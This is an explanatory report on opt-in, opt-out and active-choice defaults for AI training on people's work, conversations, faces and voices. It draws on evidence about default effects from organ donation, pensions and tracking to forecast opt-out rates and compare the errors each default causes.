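# Opt-in and opt-out defaults for AI: training data, personal data, likeness and voice

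## What opt-in and opt-out mean when an AI system uses a person's work, data, face or voice

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers train their models on pictures, text, video and conversations that other people made, and many of the resulting systems can produce new images and recordings that resemble real people. Some of the people whose material or likeness is used would agree if asked and others would refuse, but many are never asked. Legislators, judges and companies therefore set defaults, which are rules for what a developer may do with a person's work, data, face or voice if that person does nothing.

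Take an illustrator who lives in the European Union. She shows her drawings on her own website, posts on Instagram, uses a chatbot to draft emails to clients, and uploads YouTube videos in which she draws and talks to the camera. She has never changed a setting on any of these services.

EU copyright law lets AI developers copy the drawings on her website for automated analysis unless she has reserved her rights, which in practice means adding a line of text that a crawler (a program that collects web pages) can read. In late October 2026 Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced plans to support a new signal of this kind, as Cooper (2026) explains in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, but she would still have to add it. If her chatbot is Anthropic's Claude, the default has changed. Until September 2025 Anthropic trained on a consumer's conversations only if the user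 had switched that on. Since then it may train on them unless the user switches it off, as Wheeler (2025) recorded in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*.

Other companies may not train AI on her YouTube videos unless she turns on a setting. YouTube's *Your content & third-party training* says that creators who object don't need to do anything. But Google, which owns YouTube, trains its own models on the same videos, and TheWrap's *YouTube Videos Are Being Used to Train Google's AI 'Responsibly'* reports that creators cannot opt out.

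An opt-out default can also cover the illustrator's face. In July 2026 Meta launched a feature that let users put any adult's likeness into a generated image by tagging that person's public Instagram account. According to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026), account holders had to opt out to prevent this, and Meta did not notify them when someone used their likeness. Meta withdrew the feature within days. If the illustrator does nothing, she is therefore treated as refusing outside companies on YouTube and as consenting almost everywhere else.

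### Default, opt-in, opt-out and active choice

Under an opt-in rule, nobody may use a person's work, data, face or voice unless that person has agreed first. Under an opt-out rule, a developer may use this material unless the person has objected. Active choice has no default, so the person must answer yes or no before continuing. A sign-up question is an active choice only if neither answer is ticked in advance, since otherwise someone who clicks through has accepted a default.

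Google's training on YouTube videos fits none of these descriptions, because the creator has no choice to make. Opt-outs also differ a good deal in how much work they take. Twitch, Amazon's live-streaming site, gives streamers a switch at the bottom of a settings page. Instagram users in the UK and the EU who do not want Meta to use their information for AI can go through a privacy centre to a form that asks them to write down why they object, as Cole (2026) describes in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*.

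Journalists, lawyers and researchers often use "opt-in" and "opt-out" the other way round. In August 2026 Twitch announced that Amazon would train its models on streamers' content unless they turned off a new setting. That is an opt-out rule, but 404 Media's *Twitch is Mining Peoples' Streams to Train Amazon's AI* says "All users are opted in by default." Meta's Instagram feature was also opt-out, but Bueno Rebolledo and Dey, in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*, called it "an automatic opt-in", as did the law firm CMS. YouTube's rule is opt-in because outside companies need the creator's agreement first, but in the headline of *YouTube will let creators consent to AI training* (2024), Tubefilter described YouTube as opting creators out by default.

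People often confuse "opted in", which describes a person's starting status, with "opt-in", which describes the step she has to take. Under an opt-out rule, everyone is included from the start.

The labels can mislead someone drafting a policy. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) calls for "opt-out by default", meaning that a creative work should not be used until its rightsholder has agreed. A hurried reader might mistake this for support for an opt-out law, which would do the reverse. It is safer to ignore the label and call a rule opt-out if the use goes ahead when someone never replies.

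### Training, generation and publication

A developer or platform can ask for consent at three stages. At training, the developer copies the illustrator's drawings into a dataset and uses them to build a model. At generation, which engineers call inference, a user asks the finished model for a picture and may name her, upload one of her drawings or tag her account. At publication, the user posts the result, prints it on a T-shirt or puts it in an advertisement.

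Consent at one stage does not imply consent at another. An artist might let a developer train on her drawings and still object to strangers ordering pictures in her style. Refusing training also does not protect her when someone generates an image, because an image generator that accepts photographs as input can produce a likeness of someone who appears nowhere in its training data.

Hutiri and colleagues, who work at Sony AI, think the debate has focused too much on training. Consent to training covers every later use of the model, and the rightsholder has no direct control over what the model produces. Developers can also train later models on the output of earlier ones, after which nobody can trace the original works. If consent is instead sought when the model generates something, the rightsholder can attach conditions. In their example, a user asks for the song "Rolling in the Deep"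 in the voice of the musician Grimes. The system they propose looks up both in a registry of consents. It refuses the request because Grimes lets people use her voice with their own original recordings but not to transform an existing song. The song also has no entry in the registry, which the system treats as a lack of consent.

They concede several weaknesses. A request for "an anime picture" names no artist, so the system has no one to ask. Famous artists would gain more than unknown ones, because users name them. Nobody has yet established how accurately software could enforce such conditions, or who should run the registry. Consent at generation would give nothing to an illustrator whom no user ever names, since her drawings may matter to the system only during training.

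### Why training is hard to undo

Before training, her drawings are files in a dataset, and an engineer can find and delete them. During training, each example slightly shifts the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers that every other example also shifts. Afterwards, no identifiable part of the model holds her work. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that an engineer can delete an entry from a database but cannot locate one training example among a model's parameters and remove it.

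AI companies also compare models with databases, but to reassure users. In *How do you use personal data in model training?*, Anthropic says that models do not store text like a database. That is a fair account of how a model works, but parts of a particular work can still come back out because, as Bogen and colleagues note, models also memorise some of their training data almost exactly.

The clean remedy is to train a new model from scratch on a dataset without her drawings. For today's largest models the cost is often prohibitive, and another person's request would mean retraining again, though a developer could save up requests and handle many in one run. Researchers have looked for cheaper alternatives, known as machine unlearning. Some methods organise training so that the developer has to redo only part of it, and these give the same guarantee as starting again. Others adjust the existing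 model's parameters and offer a probabilistic assurance that the result resembles a retrained model. Researchers developed nearly all methods of this second kind for models that sort inputs into fixed categories, and they do not carry over directly to models that generate text or images. A survey of open problems, *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), describes the fundamental limits of unlearning as largely unknown.

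A company can also block certain outputs without changing the model, for instance by rejecting any prompt that contains the illustrator's name. People sometimes call this unlearning too, a usage that the paper *Position* (2026) criticises. The test for deletion is whether the model matches one retrained without the specified data. A filter is not designed to meet this test, since her drawings still influence the model. Deletion does not guarantee that the model will be unable to produce similar images. In an example from Bogen and colleagues, a developer could remove every copyrighted image of Spiderman, retrain the model, and still have one that can draw something resembling him.

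For these reasons an opt-out normally affects only future training. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains that turning training off keeps a user's conversations out of future runs, but her data stays in models already trained and runs already started. Twitch's switch also blocks only future training, according to eWeek's *Twitch AI Training Is On by Default*. TechSpot's *Twitch finally gives streamers an AI training opt-out* (2026) reports that the switch arrived after Amazon had used streamers' content for years. Someone who opts in late loses much less, because her material can join the next run. This difference is one reason the default matters more for AI training than for, say, a mailing list.

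### Who sets the default

Legislatures set some defaults directly. EU law permits text and data mining, the automated analysis of copied works, unless the rightsholder objects. In October 2026, Australia's government was considering an opt-out mechanism for AI training. All 23 members of the Creators' Rights Alliance, a British coalition, signed a letter against it, which the coalition published as *Alliance members write joint letter to the Australian Government* (2026).

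Where a statute does not mention AI, judges set the default by deciding whether an older right covers the new use. American courts are doing this under fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's permission. If a court finds the copying fair, inclusion is the default and the owner has no right to object. If it finds the copying unfair, the developer needs permission first, which is opt-in. (Copyright is one of four bodies of law that bear on the illustrator's material, along with data protection, the right of publicity and the newer statutes on digital replicas.)

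Companies choose the default where the law leaves them room, and the same company may choose different defaults in different places. Cole, whose Meta accounts are based in the US, could not find the option to object to Meta's use of her information for AI until she made her connection appear to come from London. The form then rejected her because of her region. Companies can also change their defaults faster than legislatures can. Anthropic reversed its default for chatbot conversations with a revised privacy policy, and Meta dropped its Instagram feature three days after launch, under pressure from users and from SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union.

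The fourth kind of default-setter is a platform or other intermediary that acts in the illustrator's name, which makes it easy to overlook. Suppose she also sells prints through an online shop on Shoptet, an e-commerce platform popular in the Czech Republic and Slovakia. Shoptet writes a refusal of AI training into the file that each shop presents to crawlers, and it stays there unless the shopkeeper changes the setting. If she had built the shop with Squarespace, another website service, the refusal would be available but switched off until she selected it. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, uses the term delegated consent for a signal that an intermediary sets on behalf of its users. Such a signal can reverse the effect of a legal default. The EU rule is opt-out, but for the owner of a Shoptet shop it works like opt-in, since a developer who respects the signal may not train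 on her pages until she changes the setting.

Lawenda distinguishes three designs open to a platform. It can preset a refusal and tell owners how to change it, which protects the most sites. It can ask each owner during sign-up, so the answer reflects a decision somebody actually made. Or it can set nothing and leave the matter to the owner. Lawenda calls this "no default", but in the EU an owner who then does nothing is covered by the statute, which permits the copying. It is legally unsettled whether a refusal preset by a platform counts as the rightsholder's own decision.

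### The rule for silence

The default matters because most people never change it, though the size of that majority depends on the design. A company that wants material therefore has a reason to avoid opt-in. Asked why Twitch's new setting was on from the start, its chief product officer, Mike Minton, replied that "if it was opt-in, nobody would opt-in". Windows Central's *If it was opt in ... nobody would opt-in* presents the remark as an admission that everyone hates the idea.

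That may be right, but streamers who had no objection and never visited the settings page would also have failed to opt in, so Minton's prediction would have come true either way. When streamers leave the setting alone, an opt-out rule lets Amazon take material from those who dislike the idea, while an opt-in rule denies it material from those who don't mind. Lawenda is similarly careful about small websites that post no refusal, because their owners may want AI search tools to find them and the data doesn't show what they prefer. Most people covered by these rules will never answer, so the practical question is what a developer may do with the illustrator's drawings, conversations and face when she says nothing.

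## Predicting how many people will stay with the default

Mike Minton's guess that nobody would opt in to Amazon's training on Twitch streams was probably close. Legislators and product teams need more reliable predictions, and knowing why people leave settings alone helps with that. The illustrator may not know that her chatbot has a training switch, she may know and plan to deal with it next week, or she may assume that the company picked a sensible setting. The company's records would look the same in each case, but she would respond quite differently to a reminder, a shorter form or a public controversy.

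The default effect can be calculated from the share of people who act under each default, so that share is the number to predict. Suppose 5% of users opt out under an opt-out rule and 5% opt in under an opt-in rule. Then 95% of users end up in the training data under the first rule and 5% under the second, so the default effect is 90 percentage points.

### Why people leave settings alone

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, sort the reasons into ease, endorsement and endowment.

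The simplest explanation for why people stay with a default is that changing it takes effort, and even someone who intends to change it can put it off for months. If effort is the reason, each extra step should make more people stay with the default, and a one-click change should make fewer stay. The number should also fall over time, as people who were putting off the change get round to it.

Endorsement means that people read the default as advice from whoever designed the choice, such as an employer's HR department. The effect should then depend on trust. A user who thinks a company has her interests at heart will leave its setting as it is, while one who suspects the company may take the same setting as a warning. AI companies should get less help from this mechanism than employers do. Only 14% of the American adults in DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of June 2026 mostly or completely trusted large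 AI companies to protect their data. (DuckDuckGo offers a rival chatbot service that it sells on privacy, so it has an interest in the answer.)

Endowment means people treat the default as something they already own. They compare every alternative with it, and losing something feels worse than gaining it feels good. A company that moves from opt-in to opt-out, as Anthropic did in 2025, should therefore meet more resistance from existing users than from new ones, who never had the earlier protection.

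These mechanisms have little effect when people hold a firm view. Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default* contrasts search engines, where few people care much and most stay with the preset engine, with environmental choices, where opinions are strong and divided and defaults have less effect. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) found that defaults have more influence on people who must decide quickly, as most people clicking through a sign-up page do.

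Jachimowicz and colleagues tried to find out which mechanism contributes most to the effect of defaults. Two trained coders read 58 sets of results from earlier experiments and rated how strongly each design would have triggered ease, endorsement and endowment. Defaults had larger effects in designs rated higher for endorsement or endowment, but ease made no detectable difference.

Effort may still matter, because the ratings were rough and few of the experiments had varied the effort of opting out. Governments do vary it. Chile at first let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and later required a notarised statement. AI opt-outs differ almost as widely, from Twitch's switch to Meta's written objection, so effort probably matters more for them than it did in the experiments.

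### Organ donation

The behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein published the best-known evidence on defaults, an online experiment, in *Science* in 2003. They asked 161 people to imagine they had just moved to a new American state. Some read that residents were not organ donors unless they signed up, and others that residents were donors unless they declined. A third group had to choose with no default. Everyone could change their status with one mouse click.

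Under the opt-in rule, 42% chose to be donors, compared with 82% under the opt-out rule and 79% of those with no default. Since a click takes almost no effort, the work of switching cannot explain much of the gap between 42% and 82%. The group with no default is more useful to anyone setting a rule, because it suggests what people say when they have to answer. That group answered much as the opt-out group did, so the opt-in default moved people away from the answer most of them would have given.

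Johnson and Goldstein then compared European countries. In the four with opt-in rules, the share of people who had agreed to donate ranged from 4% in Denmark to 28% in the Netherlands. In the opt-out countries, the share who had not objected ranged from 86% in Sweden to 99.98% in Austria. The Dutch government had sent more than 12 million letters asking citizens to register, in a country of 15.8 million people, but the consent rate had not changed.

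The comparison measures how few people act, under either rule and even after a letter from the government. These percentages are often misquoted as rates of willingness to donate, but an Austrian who has never heard of the rule counts as consenting.

The effect on actual donations was far smaller. Johnson and Goldstein estimated from 1991 to 2001 data that an opt-out rule raised deceased donation from 14.1 to 16.4 donors per million people, or about 16%, after controlling for religion, education and transplant infrastructure. Later researchers have struggled to find even that increase. Arshad and colleagues compared opt-in and opt-out countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich states, in 2019. They found no difference in deceased donation and fewer living donors in the opt-out countries, according to The Medical Republic's *Opt-out organ donation isn't enough to boost supply*.

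Countries with opt-out laws differ from others in many ways, which weakens comparisons between them. Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*, instead followed five countries that had switched from opt-in to opt-out: Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales. Donation rates did not jump after the switch or begin to climb faster. If anything, they fell slightly, by 2.6%. More than 30 other opt-out countries lacked usable data, and the pandemic depressed donation towards the end of the period.

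*Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, a newer analysis of countries that switched to opt-out between 2000 and 2023, estimates that deceased donation rose by 7%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Living donation fell by 29%. Further experiments in the paper suggest this is because people under an opt-out rule believe deceased donors already supply enough organs.

The effect of presumed consent on donation is still disputed. The review *Does changing defaults save lives? (2019)* found higher donation under presumed consent, though it called the default one factor among many, and a study of a few countries can easily miss a real rise of 5% or 10%. Even so, the default changes registration by 60 points or more, but donations by only a little or not at all. The Max Planck Society's *Organ donation*, a statement on the Dallacker study, stresses the role of relatives in the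 decision, even under presumed consent, and the need to invest in hospitals.

An AI default also changes legal status before it changes outcomes. If the illustrator reserves her rights on her own website, a developer may still collect copies of her drawings that clients have posted elsewhere. Someone forecasting the effect of a new rule should first decide whether to predict the number of objections or what ends up in the training data.

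### Pension saving

In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) studied a large American company that began automatically enrolling new employees in its 401(k) plan, a pension account that employees pay into from their wages. Employees previously had to sign up themselves, and new hires could still opt out. Fifteen months after the change, participation was 48 percentage points higher among new hires and 11 points higher across the company, according to a later summary by Choi, Laibson and colleagues. The company-wide figure is lower because automatic enrolment covered only people hired after it began.

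Many of the automatically enrolled employees also kept the preset contribution rate and the preset fund, a combination that few earlier employees had chosen for themselves. Madrian and Shea attributed this to inertia and to employees treating the default as investment advice. The effort and endorsement mechanisms therefore both seem to have influenced a decision that involved real money.

The default effect partly fades over time. According to figures in *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), about 55% of employees hired under an opt-in rule had joined by their second month, and about 80% by their twentieth. Much of the default effect in the early months was therefore delay. Employees who join a pension late miss some contributions, but people who opt out of AI training late can lose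 the choice entirely, because opting out in month twenty does nothing about a model trained in month three. The most useful forecast is therefore the share of people who will have acted by the next training run.

People do leave defaults that take something they notice. Beshears, Guo and colleagues, in *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate*, examined a retirement plan that took 12% of pay unless the employee chose otherwise, far more than the usual default. After a year 25% of employees were still at the default rate, compared with about half in typical plans with lower defaults. Employees can see a deduction of that size on every payslip, but nothing comparable reminds the illustrator that a company is training on her emails.

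The long-run gains from automatic enrolment have also turned out smaller than the early studies suggested. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied savings as well as enrolment in nine 401(k) plans. Employees change jobs, often before the employer's contributions have become theirs to keep, and many withdraw the balance when they leave. Many also opt out of automatic escalation, which raises the contribution rate each year. After accounting for all this, the researchers found that automatic enrolment raised saving by 0.6% of income in the long run.

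The Center for Retirement Research at Boston College's *Savings Boost from Auto-Enrollment Wanes Over Time* compares the saving rates of employees hired before and after their firms adopted automatic enrolment and escalation together. The gap was 3.5% of income under optimistic assumptions, but 0.8% with actual behaviour. Automatic enrolment still changed who was in the plan, but it was a mistake to treat participation in the first year as if it were savings at retirement.

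### What survives the meta-analyses

A meta-analysis pools many studies into one estimate. Researchers often use Cohen's *d* to put different outcomes on a single scale. It is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 comparisons of opt-in with opt-out, covering 73,675 people, and found an average effect size of *d* = 0.68. In the studies with a yes-or-no outcome, people chose an option about 27 percentage points more often when it was the default. The results varied widely. Of the 58 comparisons, 46 found a clear effect in the expected direction, ten found no clear effect and two found the reverse.

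That spread matters more for prediction than the average does. Jachimowicz and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval for the average of 0.53 to 0.83. With 58 comparisons, an interval that wide implies that the true effects vary across settings with a standard deviation of roughly 0.6, almost as large as the average itself. About two thirds of settings would then have effects between 0.1 and 1.3, or 5 to 60 percentage points for a yes-or-no question on which people are fairly evenly split. Someone who knows only that a setting is a default can therefore predict very little about how large its effect will be.

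Critics have also attacked the average as part of a wider dispute about nudges, which are changes to how a choice is presented that leave every option open. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) pooled more than 200 publications and reported an average *d* of 0.43. Journals prefer positive findings, so experiments that find no effect tend to go unpublished. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data with a method that estimates how many results are missing, and the average fell to 0.04.

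Defaults belong to the group that Mertens and colleagues call "structure" nudges. Before correction, this group had the largest average effect, 0.58. Maier and colleagues cut that to 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43. When they kept only the most precise result from each study, the figure was 0.23. They describe the evidence for this group as undecided, whereas they report evidence against an effect for nudges that supply information or reminders. The group also includes other interventions, such as changes in portion size, so 0.12 is not an estimate for defaults alone.

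Critics have also challenged the correction. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91% of the published estimates are positive, while the corrected models assume that true effects spread evenly around their average. Under that assumption, an average near zero implies that many negative effects went unpublished. That is possible, but the same data would arise if most nudges did very little, a few did a lot, and hardly any backfired. Even in Maier and colleagues' model, the effects that go in the expected direction average 0.26. The statistics blog Data Colada calls the pooled averages meaningless because the studies have so little in common.

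The evidence for defaults is stronger than the evidence for nudges in general. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022), one of the most sceptical replies to Mertens and colleagues, names defaults as an exception. A separate meta-analysis, *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, estimates a *d* of 0.58 for defaults, with a range from 0.17 to 1.00. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked their own collection for missing studies and concluded that, if anything, large effects were missing, though they acknowledge that such tests are unreliable when results vary this much. It is reasonable to believe that defaults usually change what people end up with, sometimes by a great deal, but to distrust any single figure for the size of the effect.

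### Tracking, advertising and health records

Choices about personal data resemble choices about AI training more than pension choices do. The share of people who depart from the default on personal data ranges from almost none to a majority.

The lowest figure comes from online advertising. From 2010 the American advertising industry put a small "AdChoices" icon on adverts, which people could click to opt out of targeting based on their browsing. In *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* (2020), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Shaoyin Du examined transactions on an advertising exchange and found that only 0.23% of American ad impressions (single showings of an advert) went to users who had opted out, although surveys at the time found widespread concern about privacy. The share of people who had ever opted out was probably higher, because the figure counts impressions rather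 than people and the opt-out was a cookie that disappeared when users cleared their browsers, but even several times 0.23% would be a very small share.

England's National Health Service (NHS) has had a higher opt-out rate. Since 2018 patients have been able to stop their confidential records from being used for research and planning. Roughly 3% had done so by the spring of 2021, when the government announced that it would collect family doctors' records in a central database. Campaigners and newspapers took up the issue, and more than a million people opted out in one month. The total reached about 5%, and the government postponed the scheme. Even after this publicity, about 95% of patients had stayed with the default.

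Until April 2021, an iPhone app could read an identifier that lets advertisers follow a person from app to app, unless the user had found a setting that restricted it. Since then, Apple has required apps to first show a prompt with two buttons, "Ask App Not to Track" and "Allow". Estimates of the share of people who allow tracking have mostly fallen between a quarter and a half, depending on which apps and users each analytics firm counts. By most of these estimates, between half and three quarters of people refuse when asked, although almost nobody clicked the AdChoices icon, which deals with much the same subject.

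The two cases differ in more than their defaults. iPhone owners differ from web users in general, Apple worded the prompt in a way that makes tracking sound unattractive, and one switch lets a user refuse every app at once. But those differences could hardly explain the whole gap between 0.23% and a majority. Most of the people who disliked tracking had never used an opt-out that had been available to them for years.

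In Johnson and Goldstein's organ donation experiment, people with no default answered much like the opt-out group, so an opt-out rule came close to what people wanted. With tracking, most people who must answer refuse, so an opt-in rule comes closer. Hardly anyone changes the default in either case, so only asking people directly shows this difference in what they want.

### What is known about AI training

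Surveys suggest that many chatbot users, like many of the people who ignored AdChoices, do not know there is anything to decide. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants. More than 80% were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but roughly 60% did not know whether their own assistant trained on those conversations. DuckDuckGo reported that 53% of American adults did not know, or were unsure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default.

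Zou, who works for the company Profound, also counted how many of five protective tools, such as temporary chats and deletion of the chat history, each person had used. Knowing the training policy was associated with using 0.34 more tools, and each extra point of concern on a five-point scale with using 0.17 more. Zou concludes that the problem is mainly a lack of information. That conclusion may be premature, because a survey cannot show whether the knowledge or the tool use came first, and someone who looks for a privacy setting will learn the training policy on the way. Users' choices between hypothetical plans also suggest that training is a modest worry for many of them. They valued a guarantee against training at about $3 a month and one against human reviewers at about $11.

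Few studies record what people did with an actual training switch. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement (2026)* covers people who use chatbots for emotional support. Of those shown the training opt-out, 14% said they had used it in earlier emotional conversations, and many were confused about how training works. In a small study of students, *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use (2026)*, four opted out and five kept the default. One of the five at first wanted to opt out but changed their mind after reading the setting's description, which followed ChatGPT's wording. The researchers put the control in a panel in front of the students, so the opt-out rate can't be used to predict how many people would opt out through a switch in a menu.

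No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly assigned people to an opt-in or an opt-out default for AI training. The closest is *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), in which participants played a game where they accepted or rejected offers of money, and some could choose whether their decisions would train an AI. Most opted in, and most declined to read the explanation of how the training worked. The experiment varied whether people had a choice and how much information they received, but not the default. Decisions in a laboratory game are also much less private than a year of conversations. Anyone predicting how many people will stay with an AI default therefore has to rely on evidence from other fields, and cannot yet check the prediction against a direct test.

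### Turning the evidence into a range

The cases above give a forecaster some reference points.

| Setting | What people had to do | Share who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted adverts, US | Click an icon and opt out | 0.23% of ad impressions |
| NHS records, England | Register an objection | About 3%, then 5% after publicity |
| Chatbot training, users seeking emotional support | Find and change a setting | 14%, by their own account |
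| Organ donation, opt-in countries in Europe | Sign up as a donor | 4% to 28% |
| US pension plan with a 12% default | Change the contribution | 75% within a year |
| iPhone tracking | Answer a prompt | About half to three quarters refused |

A forecaster can start with the case closest to the planned design. The most important factor is whether people will see a question. The top three rows apply if people have to look for the setting, and the last row applies if a prompt stops them until they answer. Pension defaults are a poor guide to AI training defaults because pension deductions are visible and the sums are large.

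The next step is to check the comparison by building the estimate from its parts. The share of people who opt out is roughly the share who object, multiplied by the share of objectors who know the setting exists, multiplied by the share of that group who finish opting out.

The illustrator's chatbot has a training switch that is on by default and sits in a settings menu. In DuckDuckGo's survey, 58% were uncomfortable with training on their conversations and 30% were very uncomfortable, so the share who object might lie between 30% and 58%. According to the two surveys, 40% to 47% of people know about the training. Nobody has measured how many of those who object and know about it change the setting, so the forecaster has to assume a wide range, such as a quarter to three quarters. Multiplying the three low figures gives 3% who would opt out, and multiplying the three high figures gives about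 20%, so between 80% and 97% of users would stay in the training data.

The 14% among people who use chatbots for emotional support is towards the top of this range, as one would expect for people with unusually private conversations. The calculation assumes that people who object are no more likely than others to know about the setting. If they are better informed, the true figure will be higher.

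The same method works for opt-in, except that far fewer people will follow through, because a person who is happy to share her conversations gains little by switching the setting on. Suppose that 42% to 70% of users are willing, that 40% to 47% know about the setting, and that between one in fifty and one in four of those who are both willing and aware switch it on. The share who opt in is then between 0.3% and 8%, so Minton's "nobody" is only a slight exaggeration. On these assumptions the default effect for a chatbot is at least 70 percentage points, well above the average of 27 that Jachimowicz and colleagues found. Most chatbot users never see the question, unlike participants in most experiments.

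Publicity raises the share of people who know they can opt out. If a scandal lifted that share to 80%, the predicted share who opt out would rise from 3–20% to about 6–35%, and the NHS episode suggests that this can happen within a month. One-click tools raise the share who follow through, and a tool that covers many services at once, like the iPhone's single switch, saves people from repeating the job. Strong feelings raise both shares, since people who care will look for the setting and put up with a long form.

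Other things make people more likely to stay with the default. Fewer people finish opting out when it takes extra steps, or when the form rejects people from the wrong region, as Meta's did to Cole. Some people doubt that opting out will work, and even one student who did it was not fully confident that it would keep private material from later use. A reassuring description beside the switch can reduce the number who object, and so can the layout of the screen, as experiments with cookie banners have found. When a company asks during sign-up, people in a hurry are more likely to keep whichever answer it has ticked in advance.

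Counts of past opt-outs can mislead a forecast, because a recorded objection may not reflect anyone's decision. On the national webs that Lawenda measured, vendors' presets produced between 15% and 78% of the opt-outs from AI training. Where that share was highest, a legislator who treated every opt-out as the website owner's choice would badly overestimate how many owners act for themselves.

A forecaster should still report the whole range. Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Choice Architecture Interventions*, warn that a nudge that is highly effective in some conditions can do nothing in others. Jachimowicz and colleagues advise anyone who sets a default to test it first, and a chatbot company is unusually well placed to do that. It could give a few thousand new users the opt-in setting, give a few thousand the opt-out setting, and ask a third group to choose,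 with neither answer ticked in advance. After three months it would know how many people change each default and, by comparison with the third group, how many of the others kept it only because they weren't asked.

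## Weighing the two kinds of error and choosing a default

A forecast of how many people will keep a default isn't enough to choose one. Suppose the illustrator never finds the setting that controls whether her chatbot conversations are used for training. If she would have refused, an opt-out rule lets the company train on them against her wishes, which is wrongful inclusion. If she would have agreed, an opt-in rule keeps them out, which is wrongful exclusion. The simplest way to choose is to estimate how many errors each default would cause, decide how bad each kind of error is, and pick the default that would do less total harm.

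### The decision rule

Let p be the share of people who would permit the use if asked. Many people will never change the setting, so let a_in be the share of permitters who opt in under an opt-in rule, and a_out the share of objectors who opt out under an opt-out rule. L is the loss from one wrongful inclusion, and G is the loss from one wrongful exclusion.

Under opt-out, the errors are the objectors who do nothing, who make up (1 − p)(1 − a_out) of the population. Under opt-in, they are the permitters who do nothing, who make up p(1 − a_in). Leaving aside the cost of acting, opt-in does better when

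(1 − p)(1 − a_out)L > p(1 − a_in)G

Suppose that 600 of 1,000 people would permit the use and 400 would object, and that 5% of those who disagree with the default opt out or in. Under opt-out, 20 objectors opt out and the developer wrongly includes the other 380. Under opt-in, 30 permitters opt in and the developer wrongly excludes the other 570. Opt-out therefore does better if the two errors are equally bad, but opt-in does better if wrongly including someone is more than 1.5 times as bad as wrongly excluding someone.

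Now suppose that only 100 of the 1,000 would permit the use, and that the objectors feel strongly enough that 20% of them opt out, while 5% of the permitters opt in. Opt-out produces 720 wrongful inclusions and opt-in produces 95 wrongful exclusions. Opt-in does better if L is above about 0.13G, which holds even if a wrongful exclusion is seven times as bad as a wrongful inclusion.

The last two rows of the table change one number in the first case.

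| Would permit | Objectors who opt out | Permitters who opt in | Wrongful inclusions under opt-out | Wrongful exclusions under opt-in | Opt-in does better if L exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 5% | 380 | 570 | 1.5G |
| 10% | 20% | 5% | 720 | 95 | 0.13G |
| 60% | 50% | 5% | 200 | 570 | 2.85G |
| 60% | 5% | 60% | 380 | 240 | 0.63G |

If hardly anyone acts under either rule, the two terms for acting nearly cancel out, and opt-in does better when L/G is greater than p/(1 − p), the odds that a person would agree. In most cases, then, p is the most important number to estimate accurately. The exceptions are designs that make opting in much easier than opting out, or the reverse. The case for opt-out is stronger if half of objectors manage to use it, and the case for opt-in is stronger if the developer asks people directly.

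The opt-out forecast for the illustrator's chatbot used ranges of 42% to 70% for p, 10% to 35% for a_out, and 1% to 12% for a_in. With these ranges, opt-in does better if L is above a threshold somewhere between 0.7G and 3.6G. Better data on behaviour would narrow that range, but someone would still have to judge how bad it is to train on the conversations of a person who would have said no.

### Estimating how many people would agree

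Surveys of writers put p anywhere from 3% to more than half, largely because the researchers asked about different terms. *Australian Authors' Sentiment on Generative AI* (Liang, Barrington and colleagues, 2025) reports a late-2024 survey of 419 members of the Australian Society of Authors. Of these, 79% would not let developers train on their existing works at any price. About three quarters of the rest expected money, and half of those who did would accept no less than $1,000 per work. On these figures, p is 21% if the developer pays whatever writers ask, about 13% if it pays just under $1,000 per work, and about 5% if it pays nothing.

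*Who Controls Knowledge in the Age of AI* (Brand, Carrera and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap among academics. The MIT Press wrote to about 6,000 of its authors, and more than 850 replied. Half of the respondents were open to licensing their books for training on conditions such as fair pay and reliable attribution. Only 3% supported use without consent, payment or credit, and another 3% would accept it with credit alone. The Authors Guild's *AG AI Survey Reveals Authors Overwhelmingly Want Consent and Compensation* also reports 3% support for use without consent or payment.

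The value of p therefore depends on the use and its terms, not just on the group of people, so the two sides of the rule may need different values. People usually receive no payment under an opt-out rule, so the share of objectors there should come from a question about free use. Under opt-in, a developer can offer money or credit, which leads some objectors to give permission.

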